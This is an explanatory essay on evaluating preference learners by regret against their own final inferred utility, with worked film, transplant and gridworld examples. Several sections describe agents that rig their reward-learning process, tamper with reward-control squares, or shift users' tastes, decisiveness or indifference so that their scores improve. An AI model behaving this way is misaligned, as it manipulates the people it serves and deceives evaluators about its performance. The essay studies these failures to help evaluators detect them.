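# Scoring a preference learner by regret against the utility it ends up inferring

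## How regret is used to score a preference learner

A preference learner infers what a person wants from their choices, ratings or answers, and acts on the inference. Film recommenders are a familiar example, and some personal assistants and tutoring chatbots also work this way. Researchers often score these systems by regret, which measures how much worse the system's choices were than the best ones available. To identify the best choices, an evaluator needs some account of what the person wanted. The evaluator can use the system's own account from the end of the interaction, but the resulting score is partly circular. No published paper appears to examine exactly that score, so the argument about it has to draw on related work, chiefly on preference elicitation and on preferences that change over time.

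An assistant might recommend one film an evening for ten evenings. Each evening it picks a thriller, a comedy or a documentary, the viewer rates the film, and the assistant revises its estimate of the viewer's taste. Afterwards, an evaluator wants to know whether the films suited the viewer, and whether the assistant has learned the viewer's taste well enough to go on choosing, perhaps from a catalogue of quite different films. If the viewer's taste has changed by the tenth evening, it also matters whether the recommendations caused the change.

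*Inferring Rewards from Language in Context* (2022) uses nearly this set-up in a flight-booking game called FlightPref. In each round, the user and the assistant see three flights. The user describes the one they want in the first round, and after that the assistant either guesses or asks for another description. The user's preferences are eight numbers that stay the same across rounds, and a good assistant learns them well enough to choose among flights it has not seen before.

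### Utility and regret

A utility function gives each option a number, with higher numbers for options the person prefers. In FlightPref, this number is a weighted sum of a flight's features, and the eight preference numbers are the weights. For the film viewer, suppose a documentary has a utility of 1.0, a comedy 0.6 and a thriller 0.3. The regret of a recommendation is the utility of the best available option minus the utility of the option chosen, so recommending a thriller has a regret of 1.0 − 0.3 = 0.7.

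Over several rounds there are two ways to count. Simple regret, as *Multi-Armed Sampling Problem and the End of Exploration* (2025) describes it, is the cost of the last action alone relative to the best one. Cumulative regret adds up the cost of every round. Suppose the assistant tries thrillers, then comedies, then settles on documentaries:

| Evenings | Recommendation | Regret per evening | Subtotal |
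|---|---|---|---|
| 1–3 | Thriller | 0.7 | 2.1 |
| 4–6 | Comedy | 0.4 | 1.2 |
| 7–10 | Documentary | 0 | 0 |

The simple regret is 0 because the last film was the best kind on offer, and the cumulative regret is 3.3. Simple regret suits a trial period in which bad suggestions do no harm, but cumulative regret is more suitable if the viewer watched three thrillers they didn't want.

Cumulative regret never falls, so a learner's improvement shows in the slope of its curve. The curve flattens when the system stops making mistakes that lose utility, and rises in a straight line if it keeps losing utility at the same rate. *Statistical Priors for Implicit Preferences* (2026) plots such curves for personal agents. Two baselines that put each user's record in a language model's prompt accumulated regret at a nearly constant rate, while methods that fitted a small statistical estimator for each user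 did better throughout.

Some regret is unavoidable. Puech, Salakhutdinov and Bertsimas (2026), in *Online LLM Personalization from Pairwise Preferences Across Users*, studied a tutoring chatbot that answers each question in two of six teaching styles and asks the student to pick one. A session lasts 24 questions. They charge the chatbot for both answers:

regret per question = 2 × U(best style) − U(first style shown) − U(second style shown)

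If the best style is worth 1.0 and the chatbot shows styles worth 0.8 and 0.5, the regret is 0.7. Because the two styles must differ, even a chatbot that knows the student perfectly incurs regret equal to the gap between the best and second-best styles every time. Puech and colleagues subtract this unavoidable regret before comparing methods. On students and topics not used in development, their method had 44 to 48 percent less avoidable regret than showing random pairs of styles.

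### Where the reference utility comes from

All of these sums take a utility function as given. The reference utility is the one an evaluator uses to compute regret. For a preference learner, it is the part of the score most open to dispute.

The cleanest utility to measure regret against is one the experimenter wrote down for a simulated user. *Risk-Aware Preference Learning for Stochastic Outcomes* (Tung, Wu and colleagues, 2026) simulated a robot moving among pedestrians and gave the simulated user five weights: 0.30 for progress toward the goal, 0.10 for clearance from pedestrians, 0.05 for a smooth path, −0.25 for collisions and −0.20 for forcing pedestrians off their path. The simulated user compared pairs of robot actions, and a learner tried to recover the weights from the comparisons. The true user model and the learned model then each picked an action in scenes that weren't used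 in training. Regret in each scene was the value of the true model's action minus the value of the learned model's action.

Because Tung and colleagues knew the simulated users' true weights, they could see a failure that real data would have hidden. Some of the users judged a risky action by its average outcome. Others followed cumulative prospect theory, a model from behavioural economics in which people give rare disasters too much weight and feel losses more than equal gains. A learner that assumed users judge by average outcome continued to have higher regret with the second group, even as comparisons accumulated. Tung and colleagues suggest that such a learner accounts for a fear of rare collisions by distorting the weights it infers. The results are preliminary and involve no human subjects.

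Most recent work uses some form of simulation. In *GUIDE*, Tiwari, Jabarian and colleagues (2026) score a conversational system for choosing investment portfolios by its recommendation regret against simulated investor personas. Puech and colleagues had a language model play the students and obtained reference utilities by fitting a Bradley-Terry model, which turns the difference between two options' utilities into the probability of choosing one over the other. To check the simulation, two of the authors judged 204 comparisons on the described students' behalf. The simulated student agreed with them 74.0 and 73.0 percent of the time, and they agreed with each other 69.6 percent of the time. This is decent evidence that the simulated choices are plausible readings of the profiles. But the experiment assumes that the students' preferences stay fixed during the session, so this design cannot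 detect a system that would change a real student's preferences.

When the preferences belong to real people, an evaluator can test the inferred utility by asking them further questions. Zilberstein, Anagnostides and colleagues (2026), in *Preference Elicitation for Policy Optimization and Application to Aligning Heart Transplantation*, inferred how 26 participants weigh six goals of the American heart-transplant system, such as life-years gained and survival on the waiting list. Each participant compared about 40 pairs of outcomes on average, then answered ten more randomly chosen comparisons. The inferred utility agreed with 75.8 percent of those later answers. Agreement rose to 91.2 percent when the researchers ignored disagreements over options that the model rated within 0.1 of each other.

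This checks prediction rather than regret, but the same answers could serve as a reference for a regret score. A participant's self-reports may differ between the start of the study and after the fortieth comparison, so an evaluator who uses them has to decide which report counts.

The remaining source is the final inferred utility, the system's estimate of the person's utility function at the end of the interaction. Using this estimate requires no further questions, which helps because nobody knows a living person's true utility and answering questions is a burden. The participants who abandoned the transplant study did so after 8.3 questions on average. The final estimate also draws on more data than any earlier one. In the first phase of the transplant study's method, every answer rules out weights that conflict with it, so the range of candidates is narrowest at the end.

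Another argument for using final preferences is that people learn what they want over time. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (Abdel Sadek, Bedaywi and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a film viewer who explores a range of genres before finding that thrillers are their favourite. It would be odd to score an assistant against the viewer's early guesses. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) records the same intuition, that people's wants are "generally refined over time".

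These reasons are weaker when a person's taste changes. More data improves the estimate of a stable taste, but if the taste changes halfway through, the later ratings are evidence about the later taste. Tastes can also change in ways other than refinement. Carroll and colleagues object that the intuition leaves out the system's own influence on the person.

### Low regret without knowledge of preferences

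A system can have low regret and still know very little about the person, even when the evaluator measures that regret against a reference utility obtained independently of the system.

In discussing regret-based methods, Zilberstein and colleagues point out that a small bound on regret over one set of feasible policies does not establish that the underlying utility is accurate, and that a bound for one set does not generally carry over to another. This matters in their setting because the set of achievable outcomes changes as donor supply, patients and clinical practice change. To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose a person weighs life-years and fair access equally, at 0.5 each, and a system infers weights of 0.9 and 0.1.

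| Option | Life-years | Fair access | True utility | Inferred utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Set 1, policy A | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| Set 1, policy B | 0.4 | 0.3 | 0.35 | 0.39 |
| Set 2, policy C | 0.9 | 0.2 | 0.55 | 0.83 |
| Set 2, policy D | 0.5 | 0.9 | 0.70 | 0.54 |

The system correctly picks policy A from the first set, so its regret is zero. It picks C from the second set, but the person wanted D, so its regret is 0.15. The inferred weights were equally wrong both times, but the error didn't affect the choice from the first set.

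There is a case in which regret does measure knowledge, and Zilberstein and colleagues work it out. Let the options include every possible mix of the goals, each scaled to length one, and write the person's true weights as a vector u of length one and the inferred weights as û. The best option for the person is then u itself, the system picks û, and the loss is

1 − û·u = ½‖û − u‖²

which is half the squared distance between the two sets of weights. A regret of 0.005 puts the inferred weights within 0.1 of the true ones. So regret is informative about preferences to the extent that the options are varied enough to expose a mistake, and an ordinary catalogue of films may not be.

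Abdel Sadek and colleagues find a starker version of the problem. They study a predictor that watches a person who is still learning what they like, and they use the person's true preferences to measure the regret from acting on its predictions. A crude rule that assumes at each step that the person values only what they chose last time does well on this measure. When rewards lie between 0 and 1, the rule's total regret exceeds the person's own by at most 1, so the rule ends up choosing well if the person does.

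They prove in a few lines that the full preferences stay unknown. A viewer who chooses a thriller every evening is choosing optimally whether they like only thrillers or like every kind of film equally. No method can separate these two cases from the choices alone, so in at least one of them the accumulated error in the inferred preferences grows in proportion to the number of evenings. If the thrillers then leave the catalogue, the assistant has no basis for its next recommendation. People who choose a little erratically are easier to learn from. If a person picks better options more often but not always, how often they pick the lesser ones gives information about how they rank them, and Abdel Sadek and colleagues prove that the average error can then shrink over time.

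In *Deviation-Based Learning* (2021), regret can be exactly zero even when the recommender learns nothing. This happens when the recommender passes its raw information straight to the users, who then pick the better option themselves in every round.

A low regret score should therefore be paired with another test of the inferred utility. Held-out scenes like those Tung and colleagues used, or new comparisons put to the person as in the transplant study, could reveal that the utility is inaccurate.

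### Notation for preferences that change

So far, the person's utility has been a single function. Carroll and colleagues provide a notation for cases where it is not, the dynamic-reward Markov decision process. An ordinary Markov decision process is the standard model of step-by-step decisions. It consists of a set of states, a set of actions, a rule for how actions lead from one state to the next, and one reward function. The dynamic-reward version replaces that function with a family of reward functions indexed by θ, the person's cognitive state, which includes their preferences, beliefs and emotions. The transition rule updates θ along with the rest of the state, so an action can change the cognitive state of the person evaluating it.

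The film example needs only the simplest form, in which the only state is the viewer's. Here aₜ is a recommendation and θₜ is the viewer's preferences when it arrives, with t starting at zero, so θ₀ comes before the first film and θ₁₀ after the tenth. R(aₜ; θ) is the utility of aₜ under the preferences θ. The sequence θ₀, θ₁, …, θ₁₀ is a preference history, meaning the utility functions a person holds, or would have held, over the interaction.

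Carroll and colleagues distinguish several totals that a system might maximise, three of which matter here. The initial reward scores every action by the initial preferences, θ₀, the real-time reward scores each action by the preferences held at that moment, θₜ, and the final reward scores every action by the preferences at the end. To turn each reward into a regret, the evaluator subtracts it from what the best available options would have scored by the same preferences.

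In this version of the example, the ten films are the same as before, but the viewer starts out preferring thrillers (1.0) to comedies (0.6) and comedies to documentaries (0.3), then reverses that order from the seventh evening on.

| Reference utility | Thrillers, evenings 1–3 | Comedies, evenings 4–6 | Documentaries, evenings 7–10 | Cumulative regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Initial, θ₀ | 0 | 1.2 | 2.8 | 4.0 |
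| Real-time, θₜ | 0 | 1.2 | 0 | 1.2 |
| Final, θ₁₀ | 2.1 | 1.2 | 0 | 3.3 |

The assistant behaves identically in every row. The 3.3 comes from the first table, which was calculated on the assumption that the viewer had always preferred documentaries. These sums also hold the preference history fixed, although different films might have given the viewer different tastes.

One more symbol is necessary. The assistant never observes θ₁₀, only ratings and choices, and what it has at the end is an estimate, θ̂₁₀. Self-scored regret is regret with that estimate as the reference utility:

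self-scored regret = sum over all evenings of [ best available R(a; θ̂₁₀) − R(aₜ; θ̂₁₀) ]

The regret score can be misleading because θ̂₁₀ is a poor estimate of θ₁₀. Even if the estimate is perfect, the score can be misleading if the assistant's recommendations have changed the viewer's preferences from θ₀ to θ₁₀.

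## Testing whether a regret score is circular

Self-scored regret puts one estimate to two uses, since the system also chooses by its inferred utility. Write û(a) for the number that the final inferred utility gives to option a. For a single choice,

self-scored regret of a = max û − û(a)

where max û is the highest value that û gives to any available option. The person enters this formula only through û, so the score's worth depends on how û came about.

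### Scores that are low by construction

Suppose the film assistant then picks an eleventh film, the one with the highest inferred utility. Then û(a) equals max û, so the regret is zero whatever the assistant inferred, even if it confused the viewer with a flatmate who shares the account.

The assistant chose the first ten films using earlier estimates, so their self-scored regret is above zero wherever a choice looks poor by the final estimate. Over the whole run, the score therefore measures how much the assistant's estimates changed, and it penalises learning. In the example of the viewer who always preferred documentaries, the assistant that tried thrillers and comedies first had a regret of 3.3. Its self-scored regret is also 3.3 if it ends with exactly the right utilities. Another assistant assumes from the outset that thrillers are the favourite, ignores every rating and shows ten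 thrillers. Its self-scored regret is 0, although its regret by the viewer's own preferences is 7.0.

A system can also get a low score by inferring that the person hardly cares which option they get. If the inferred utility is flat, all options are equally good and no choice has any regret. This is an old problem in inverse reinforcement learning, which tries to recover a reward function from observed behaviour. The abstract of *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*, an early paper in the field, names degeneracy as a key issue. *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2016) explains that if an agent's reward is zero everywhere, any way of behaving is as good as any other. More experiments can rule out many wrong reward functions, but not the one that is zero everywhere.

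The problem also arises in current methods. In *Inverse Reinforcement Learning without an Optimal Demonstrator*, Kim, Deshmukh and colleagues (2026) learn from several imperfect demonstrators. They set a limit on each demonstrator's suboptimality, their term for regret, and look for reward functions that keep every demonstrator within its limit. A constant reward always passes, because it makes everyone's suboptimality zero. They also require the rewards to add up to one, which removes differences of scale, but a constant reward can meet this condition too. Kim and colleagues warn that a solver may return such a solution, depending on its objective or how it breaks ties, and they add further steps to avoid it.

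A nearly flat utility does most of the same damage. If the assistant ends with estimates of 0.52, 0.50 and 0.49, its worst possible recommendation costs 0.03. *STARC* (2023), a paper on measuring differences between reward functions, argues that the informative quantity is the reward lost relative to the total that could be had. One simple way to apply this is to divide the regret by the range of the utility:

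relative regret = (max û − û(a)) / (max û − min û)

After rescaling, the worst of the three films has a relative regret of 1 instead of 0.03. If the utility is exactly flat, the ratio is zero divided by zero, so it is undefined, which alerts the evaluator. But rescaling doesn't help with a system that confidently maximises the wrong utility, because that system's relative regret is still zero.

### How far apart two regret scores can be

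Let u be the utility function the evaluator would ideally use, such as the viewer's true one. Let δ be the largest gap between u and û on any available option. The regret of one choice under u then differs from its regret under û by at most 2δ.

The proof compares the best options first. The option that u ranks highest has a value under û of at least max u − δ, so max û is at least max u − δ. The same argument with u and û exchanged shows that max u is at least max û − δ. The two maxima are therefore within δ of each other. The values of the chosen option, u(a) and û(a), are also within δ of each other, by the definition of δ. Regret is the maximum minus the value of the chosen option, and each part can move by at most δ, so

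| regret of a under u − regret of a under û | ≤ 2δ

If self-scored regret is zero for a single recommendation, regret under u can be as large as 2δ, but no larger. For example, if a viewer values documentaries at 1.0 and thrillers at 0.3, and the assistant infers a utility of 0.65 for both, then δ, the largest gap between the true and inferred utilities, is 0.35. Recommending a thriller has a self-scored regret of 0 but a true regret of 0.7, or 2δ. After ten thrillers, the true regret totals 7.0 and the self-scored total is still 0.

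When measuring δ, an evaluator should shift one of the two functions by the constant that makes δ smallest, which gives the tightest version of the bound. Adding the same number to every utility doesn't change any regret, but it can make δ large. For example, two viewers may have identical preferences even if one rates every film a star higher than the other.

*Quantifying Differences in Reward Functions* (2020) proves a similar result for agents that act over many steps. An agent that behaves optimally for reward B, judged by reward A, has a regret of at most

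2K/(1 − γ) × average gap between A and B

The 2 appears for the same reason as above, because one step of the proof compares the best returns and another compares the returns of the policy actually followed. The discount factor γ, a number below 1, gives later rewards less weight. K appears because the gap is now an average over a sample of situations. K is large if the agents often reach situations that are rare in the sample.

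A maze experiment in the same paper illustrates the danger. One of the reward functions, labelled Mirage, was almost indistinguishable from the true reward on the routes an expert takes. On a scale from 0 to 1 its distance from the true reward was 0.00005, no more than the measured distance of the true reward from itself. On a mixture of expert and random movements, the distance was 0.397. The return per episode with Mirage was −30.4, compared with −5.19 for the true reward. (By a theorem in *STARC*, the distance used in these measurements doesn't bound relative regret anyway.)

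The film assistant could be in the same position if it has never shown a documentary. An evaluator who checks the fit only on the films in the log will measure a small gap and trust the regret score too much. The bound depends on the largest gap over every film the assistant could have recommended. Estimating that gap requires information about the viewer obtained independently of the assistant, and the self-scored number contains none.

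### Estimation error and preference change

When the evaluator wants to know how the assistant did by the viewer's original preferences, the relevant gap is between û and the utility the viewer held at the start. Write u₀ for that utility and u₁₀ for the one the viewer holds after the tenth film. For any option a,

û(a) − u₀(a) = [û(a) − u₁₀(a)] + [u₁₀(a) − u₀(a)]

The first bracket is the estimation error, the gap between the inferred utility and the one the person holds at that moment. The second is the preference change, the gap between what the person wants now and what they wanted initially, whatever caused it. By the bound, a choice's regret under the initial preferences is at most its self-scored regret plus twice the sum of the largest estimation error and the largest preference change. If either is large, a choice can have low self-scored regret but high regret under the initial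 preferences.

An example with three viewers shows how little we can learn about this from the self-scored regret. All three start out valuing thrillers at 1.0, comedies at 0.6 and documentaries at 0.3. If a viewer's taste changes, the order reverses. The assistant infers one of these two orders for each viewer and uses it to pick the next film.

| Viewer | Favourite at the end | Inferred favourite | Next film | Self-scored regret | Regret by initial taste | Regret by final taste |
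|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Misread | Thrillers | Documentaries | Documentary | 0 | 0.7 | 0.7 |
| Changed | Documentaries | Documentaries | Documentary | 0 | 0.7 | 0 |
| Changed, but the assistant missed it | Documentaries | Thrillers | Thriller | 0 | 0 | 0.7 |

A better estimator would fix the assistant's misunderstanding of the first viewer, but it would change nothing for the second, whom the assistant already understands perfectly. Whether anything has gone wrong in the second case depends on why the viewer changed. They may have tired of thrillers, or a friend may have lent them a good documentary. If the recommendations caused the change, self-scored regret gives the system credit for it. Carroll and colleagues call the corresponding objective, the final reward, a "carte blanche for influence incentives".

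An evaluator who compares û only with the preferences recorded at the start will miss the assistant's error about the third viewer. The two agree exactly because the estimation error and the preference change cancel out, but the assistant is wrong about what the viewer now wants. To separate the error from the change, an evaluator needs independent evidence about u₁₀ as well as u₀, such as fresh comparisons of the kind that participants answered at the end of the transplant study.

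### Learning processes that the learner can shift

A system's actions partly determine the data from which it infers û. An assistant that shows only thrillers will receive ratings only for thrillers. Armstrong, Leike and colleagues (2020) analysed this dependence in *Pitfalls of learning a reward function online*, for an agent that learns its reward function while acting on it.

In their set-up, a history h is the complete record of the agent's actions and observations. A learning process is a rule that takes a complete history and returns probabilities for the possible reward functions. The value of a policy, or way of behaving, is then

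value = Σ P(h | policy) × [ Σ P(R | h) × R(h) ]

where the outer sum runs over histories and the inner one over reward functions R. The history does two jobs here. It determines how much the agent earns under each reward function, and it also determines which reward function counts. This is the same structure as self-scored regret, except that the quantity is reward and nothing is subtracted for the best available alternative.

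In the running example, a child asks a parent whether to become a banker or a doctor, and takes the answer as final. The banker reward function assigns 10 to being a banker, and the doctor reward function assigns only 1 to being a doctor. Whether the child is really learning anything depends on what the parents would say.

If the parents are sure to agree, the learning process is uninfluenceable, meaning that the learner's actions can help reveal the right answer but can't change it. The child doesn't know which career the parents favour, but asking either of them uncovers the same fact. Formally, this requires a rule that assigns probabilities to reward functions given only the environment, such that the learner's final probabilities are that rule averaged over its beliefs about the environment.

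If the child knows that the mother will say banker and the father will say doctor, the process is riggable, because the child can choose the career by choosing which parent to ask. Armstrong and colleagues define a process as unriggable if the expected reward function, the average of the possible reward functions weighted by their probabilities, is the same whatever policy the agent follows, from any point in the history onwards. Here the average depends on the policy, because it is the banker function if the child asks the mother and the doctor function if the child asks the father.

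A learning process can be unriggable but still influenceable. Suppose each parent is equally likely to say banker or doctor, independently of the other. The process is unriggable because the child faces even odds whichever parent the child asks. But in a world where the mother favours banking and the father medicine, asking the mother makes banking certain and asking the father makes medicine certain. The child can therefore influence the result, and because the two answers conflict, no single fact about that world can support both.

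Every uninfluenceable process is unriggable, but an unriggable process can still lead an agent to behave very badly. Armstrong and colleagues describe an agent about to play chess. A coin toss decides which side it plays, and it will want that side to win. Before the toss, the agent can change this so that it will want its own side to lose. The two reward functions, one for a white win and one for a black win, each keep a probability of one half, so the process is still unriggable. The agent makes the change because losing a game on purpose is much easier than winning one.

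They prove that every unriggable process has the same expected rewards as some uninfluenceable process, if the set of possible environments is large enough. This equivalence can be rather artificial. In one variant of the career example, the parents write down their answers in advance and the child sees both afterwards. Here the proof needs twelve impossible environments, in which the child's choice of whom to ask changes what the parents have already written.

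Riggable processes have a more drastic fault. One policy sacrifices reward with certainty to another if it is sure to earn less by every reward function the agent might learn. An agent with an unriggable process never does this when it maximises the value above. But if a process is riggable, there is always some relabelling of its reward functions under which the best policy does sacrifice reward with certainty, and this holds only for riggable processes. (The relabelling replaces the reward functions with others while preserving how they mix.)

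They return to the example of the child whose parents disagree and add a penalty of 1 for asking the mother, whichever career turns out to be right. Asking her is now worse under both reward functions. The child asks her anyway, because doing so yields 10 − 1 = 9 under the banker function, which is more than the 1 available under the doctor function.

### The parent-advice gridworld

Armstrong and colleagues also simulated the example with an agent that moves around a grid of twelve squares. Money lies one step north of its starting square and a stethoscope one step south. The father stands one step to the west and the mother two steps to the east. Reaching the money earns 10 under the banker function, reaching the stethoscope earns 1 under the doctor function, and each turn subtracts 0.1 under both. The agent gives each function a probability of one half until it asks a parent, and the first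 answer makes it certain of one of them.

They trained agents by Q-learning, a standard trial-and-error method, and repeated each experiment 1,000 times. They assumed the mother's answer was correct. To compare with the standard agent, they used a counterfactual construction to train a second agent that optimises what the mother would say, whether or not it asks her.

| What the parents would say | Standard agent's best policy | Value by its own learning process | Value by the mother's answer | Comparison agent |
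|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mother banker, father doctor | Ask the mother, take the money | 9.5 | 9.5 | 9.9 |
| Both doctor | Take the money without asking | 4.9 | −0.1 | 0.9 |
| All four combinations equally likely | Ask the father and obey | 5.2 | 2.45 | 5.0 |
| Both the same, either career equally likely | Ask the father and obey | 5.2 | 5.2 | 5.2 |

In the first situation, the agent wastes four turns by walking over to talk to the mother. It can already predict that she will say "banker", but only an actual conversation raises the probability to one.

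In the second situation, the agent chooses not to ask. Either parent would say doctor, which is worth little, and the money counts for half of 10 as long as the agent doesn't ask. The agent ends up with 4.9 by its own calculation and −0.1 by the correct function.

In the third situation, the agent asks the father because he is nearer than the mother, and this is the better plan under the agent's own learning process. Half the time the mother would have disagreed with him, and the agent then walks to the wrong square.

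### The gridworld scored by regret

These published figures are rewards. I calculated the regrets below, which are not in the paper, by subtracting each reward from the best possible one. The best possible reward is 9.9 by the banker function (go straight to the money) and 0.9 by the doctor function (go straight to the stethoscope).

Using regret removes part of the problem. A generous reward function no longer has an advantage, because the best result under it is also higher, and the evaluator subtracts that result. In the version with the penalty of 1, asking the mother has a regret of 10 − 9 = 1 by the function she supplies, and asking the father has a regret of 0 by the function he supplies. An agent that minimised self-scored regret would ask the father, so it would not make that particular sacrifice of reward.

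But distance still matters. Suppose the mother would say banker and the father doctor. Asking the mother and taking the money has a self-scored regret of 9.9 − 9.5 = 0.4, while asking the father and taking the stethoscope has a self-scored regret of only 0.9 − 0.7 = 0.2. Judged by the mother's answer, the agent that asks the father spends three turns and reaches the wrong square, for a reward of −0.3 and a regret of 9.9 + 0.3 = 10.2. Self-scored regret is therefore lower here for a policy far worse than the one the original agent found.

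If the agent finishes without having asked, its final belief is half banker and half doctor. An evaluator can average the two reward functions and compute regret against the result. Under the averaged function, the money is worth 4.9 and the stethoscope 0.4, so taking the money is optimal and has zero regret. But if both parents would have said doctor, the true regret is 0.9 + 0.1 = 1.0.

Alternatively, the evaluator can compute regret under each function and average the results. Taking the money has a regret of 0 under the banker function and 1.0 under the doctor function, for an average of 0.5. Asking the father has a regret of 0.2, so asking is now the better choice.

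| Policy | Regret against the single final function | Regret averaged over the possible functions | Regret by the mother's answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Mother banker, father doctor** | | | |
| Ask the mother, take the money | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| Ask the father, take the stethoscope | 0.2 | 0.2 | 10.2 |
| Take the money without asking | 0 | 0.5 | 0 |
| **Both doctor** | | | |
| Ask the mother, take the stethoscope | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.4 |
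| Ask the father, take the stethoscope | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| Take the money without asking | 0 | 0.5 | 1.0 |
| **All four combinations equally likely** | | | |
| Ask the mother and obey | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| Ask the father and obey | 0.2 | 0.2 | 2.95 |
| Take the money without asking | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

The two ways of averaging differ by the value of information. An agent that knew the correct function in advance would earn 9.9 or 0.9, which is 5.4 on average. An agent that has to act on even odds can expect at most 4.9, so finding out is worth 0.5. Regret against the averaged function leaves this value out, so a question that carries any penalty looks like a loss. An agent minimising this regret would never ask anybody, even in the third situation, where Armstrong and colleagues' reward-maximising agent does ask. This matters in practice because many preference learners report a single average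 estimate of the person's utility, and an evaluator may well use that as the reference.

Averaging the regrets stops the agent from refusing to ask, but not from choosing a convenient informant. Once the father has answered, the agent is certain, so only one function is left to average over. When all four combinations are equally likely, averaging alone makes the outcome worse. Not asking has a true regret of 0.5, whereas asking the father and obeying him has a true regret of 2.95, because his answer is independent of the mother's and the agent follows it regardless.

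In the last row of the published results, where the parents are certain to agree, self-scored regret matches true regret. Asking the father has a regret of 0.2 on both measures. Taking the money without asking has an averaged regret of 0.5, and its expected regret by the parents' shared answer is also 0.5. The measures match because, in an uninfluenceable process like this one, the agent's final probabilities are beliefs about a fact that its actions couldn't change. If those beliefs are sound, regret averaged over them equals the true regret in expectation. The self-scored number is therefore not circular in this case, provided the evaluator averages regrets instead of averaging the functions.

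The condition that beliefs be sound is hard to meet. *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* (2019) points out that an agent inferring a fixed, unobserved reward function is highly sensitive to its starting assumptions and to its model of how people produce the data. A designer has to specify that model because nobody can check it directly against the true reward. A common model treats the user as approximately rational, and it fails on data the agent has tampered with. An uninfluenceable process also doesn't guarantee good behavior, because the agent may still want more information about the person and might get it by interrogating them.

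Most working preference learners won't meet the condition. Armstrong and colleagues expect that any process humans can modify while it runs will almost certainly be riggable. A film assistant that takes new ratings every evening could have the same problem. It can't change the taste a viewer had before the first film, but it may be able to change the taste they have after the tenth. Even the earlier taste is a safe reference only if the assistant can't choose a source that misreports it, such as the viewing log of a shared account when the viewer would have answered a few questions.

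### A checklist for the reference utility

Armstrong and colleagues describe these problems with causal diagrams, in which arrows run from causes to effects. The warning sign is an arrow from the system to whatever it is supposed to be learning about. A post on the forum LessWrong, *rigging is a form of wireheading*, gives the example of a bot that is rewarded for admitting users to the secret parts of a forum if they have a right to be there. The bot checks by asking for a password, so it can earn the reward by telling the user the password while appearing to ask for it.

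*Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* gives a gridworld example. A user wants diamonds but not rocks, and two squares control how much the agent's reward function gives for each. The best policy for a standard agent is to step on the squares until the function rewards both rocks and diamonds, then collect everything. This policy has zero regret under the final reward function.

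An evaluator can look for such arrows with four questions about the reference utility.

- Who computed it? When Tung and colleagues wrote down a simulated user's weights, the learner had no part in the reference. If the system under test supplied it, a low score may only mean that the system agrees with itself.
- When? A reference from before the first recommendation can't contain any preference change that the system caused. One from the end can contain that change as well as estimation error.
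- From what data? The later comparisons in the transplant study were random. If the system chose the questions, the films on show or the informant, the evaluator needs to know what it would have inferred from other choices.
- Could the system's actions have altered it? To find out, the evaluator can trace every route from the system's actions to the reference, including what the person saw, which answers the system collected and any change in the person's taste. If one of these routes is open, the regret score needs a second reference that the system couldn't reach.

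## How the score rewards changing the user

Suppose the film assistant's final estimate is perfect. Self-scored regret is then regret under θ₁₀, the preferences the viewer holds after the tenth film. The assistant can lower this score by choosing better films or by changing θ₁₀, since the films it shows influence what the viewer wants by the tenth evening. This can happen without the assistant planning it, because developers who favour systems with low scores favour whatever behaviour produces those scores, including behaviour that changes users' preferences.

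### Three changes that lower the score

The assistant that shows ten thrillers to a viewer who values documentaries at 1.0 and thrillers at 0.3 has a regret of 7.0 if the viewer's taste stays the same.

The viewer may come to like what the assistant was already offering. If ten evenings of thrillers leave them valuing thrillers at 1.0 and documentaries at 0.3, the regret is zero, although the assistant made the same recommendations. If the assistant has few documentaries in its catalogue, changing the viewer's taste may be easier than finding good documentaries. *Large Language Models Should Learn Personalized Rather Than Aggregated Human Preferences* (2026), a position paper, describes a commercial version of this called "preference laundering", in which the system's own objectives become the user's preferences over a long interaction. The paper argues that this could happen but doesn't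 test it.

The viewer may instead come to care less about what they watch. If their utilities shrink to 0.52, 0.50 and 0.49, with documentaries still on top, ten thrillers have a regret of only 0.3. This is harder to detect than a system wrongly inferring a nearly flat utility, because new comparisons from the viewer would confirm the estimate. Relative regret still shows that thrillers are the worst choice available, but only a record of the original range, 0.7, would show that the viewer used to care much more.

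The third change makes the viewer more decisive, and therefore more predictable. Suppose the assistant offers two films each evening and plays whichever one the viewer picks. The films' utilities differ by 1. Under a logit choice rule, a standard model of imperfect choice, the viewer picks the better film with probability

P(better) = 1 / (1 + e^(−β × gap))

where the gap is the difference in utility and β is the viewer's decisiveness. At β = 0 the viewer picks at random, and at high values they almost always pick the better film. The expected regret is the gap multiplied by the chance of picking the worse one.

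| Decisiveness β | Viewer picks the better film | Expected regret per evening |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 73.1% | 0.269 |
| 4 | 98.2% | 0.018 |

Over ten evenings, the expected regret falls from 2.69 to 0.18. The assistant has learned nothing more, since it already knew both utilities and they haven't changed. Learning about other films may even become harder, because a viewer's occasional choice of a film they like less is evidence of how they rank the options, as Abdel Sadek and colleagues showed.

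Expected regret also falls if the evaluator attributes the change in behaviour to utility instead of β. The logit rule contains only the product of β and the utility gap, so choices alone can't show whether a viewer has become more decisive or has come to care more. An evaluator who holds β at 1 would explain the new behaviour by a gap of 4 instead of 1. Expected regret would then be 4 × 0.018 = 0.072, about a quarter of what it was.

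This version of the sum also connects the second and third changes. With β held at 1, expected regret is 0.048 at a gap of 0.1, 0.269 at a gap of 1 and 0.072 at a gap of 4, with a peak at a gap of about 1.3. Viewers with moderate preferences, who sometimes pick the film they like less, therefore produce the worst scores, and the score improves if their preferences become either weaker or stronger.

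Any of these changes might be welcome. A viewer can be glad to have discovered thrillers, and a student can become more decisive because a tutor explained the options well. But the score falls by the same amount if the student becomes just as decisive because the tutor left out one option's drawbacks.

### Regret compared with reward

A system that maximised reward under the viewer's final preferences would have different incentives. The table shows how the two measures score one more thriller for each of four sets of preferences the viewer might end up with.

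| Viewer at the end | Value of the thriller (reward) | Value of the best film | Regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | 0.3 | 1.0 | 0.7 |
| Enjoys every film much more | 5.3 | 6.0 | 0.7 |
| Converted to thrillers | 1.0 | 1.0 | 0 |
| Bored by every film | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0 |

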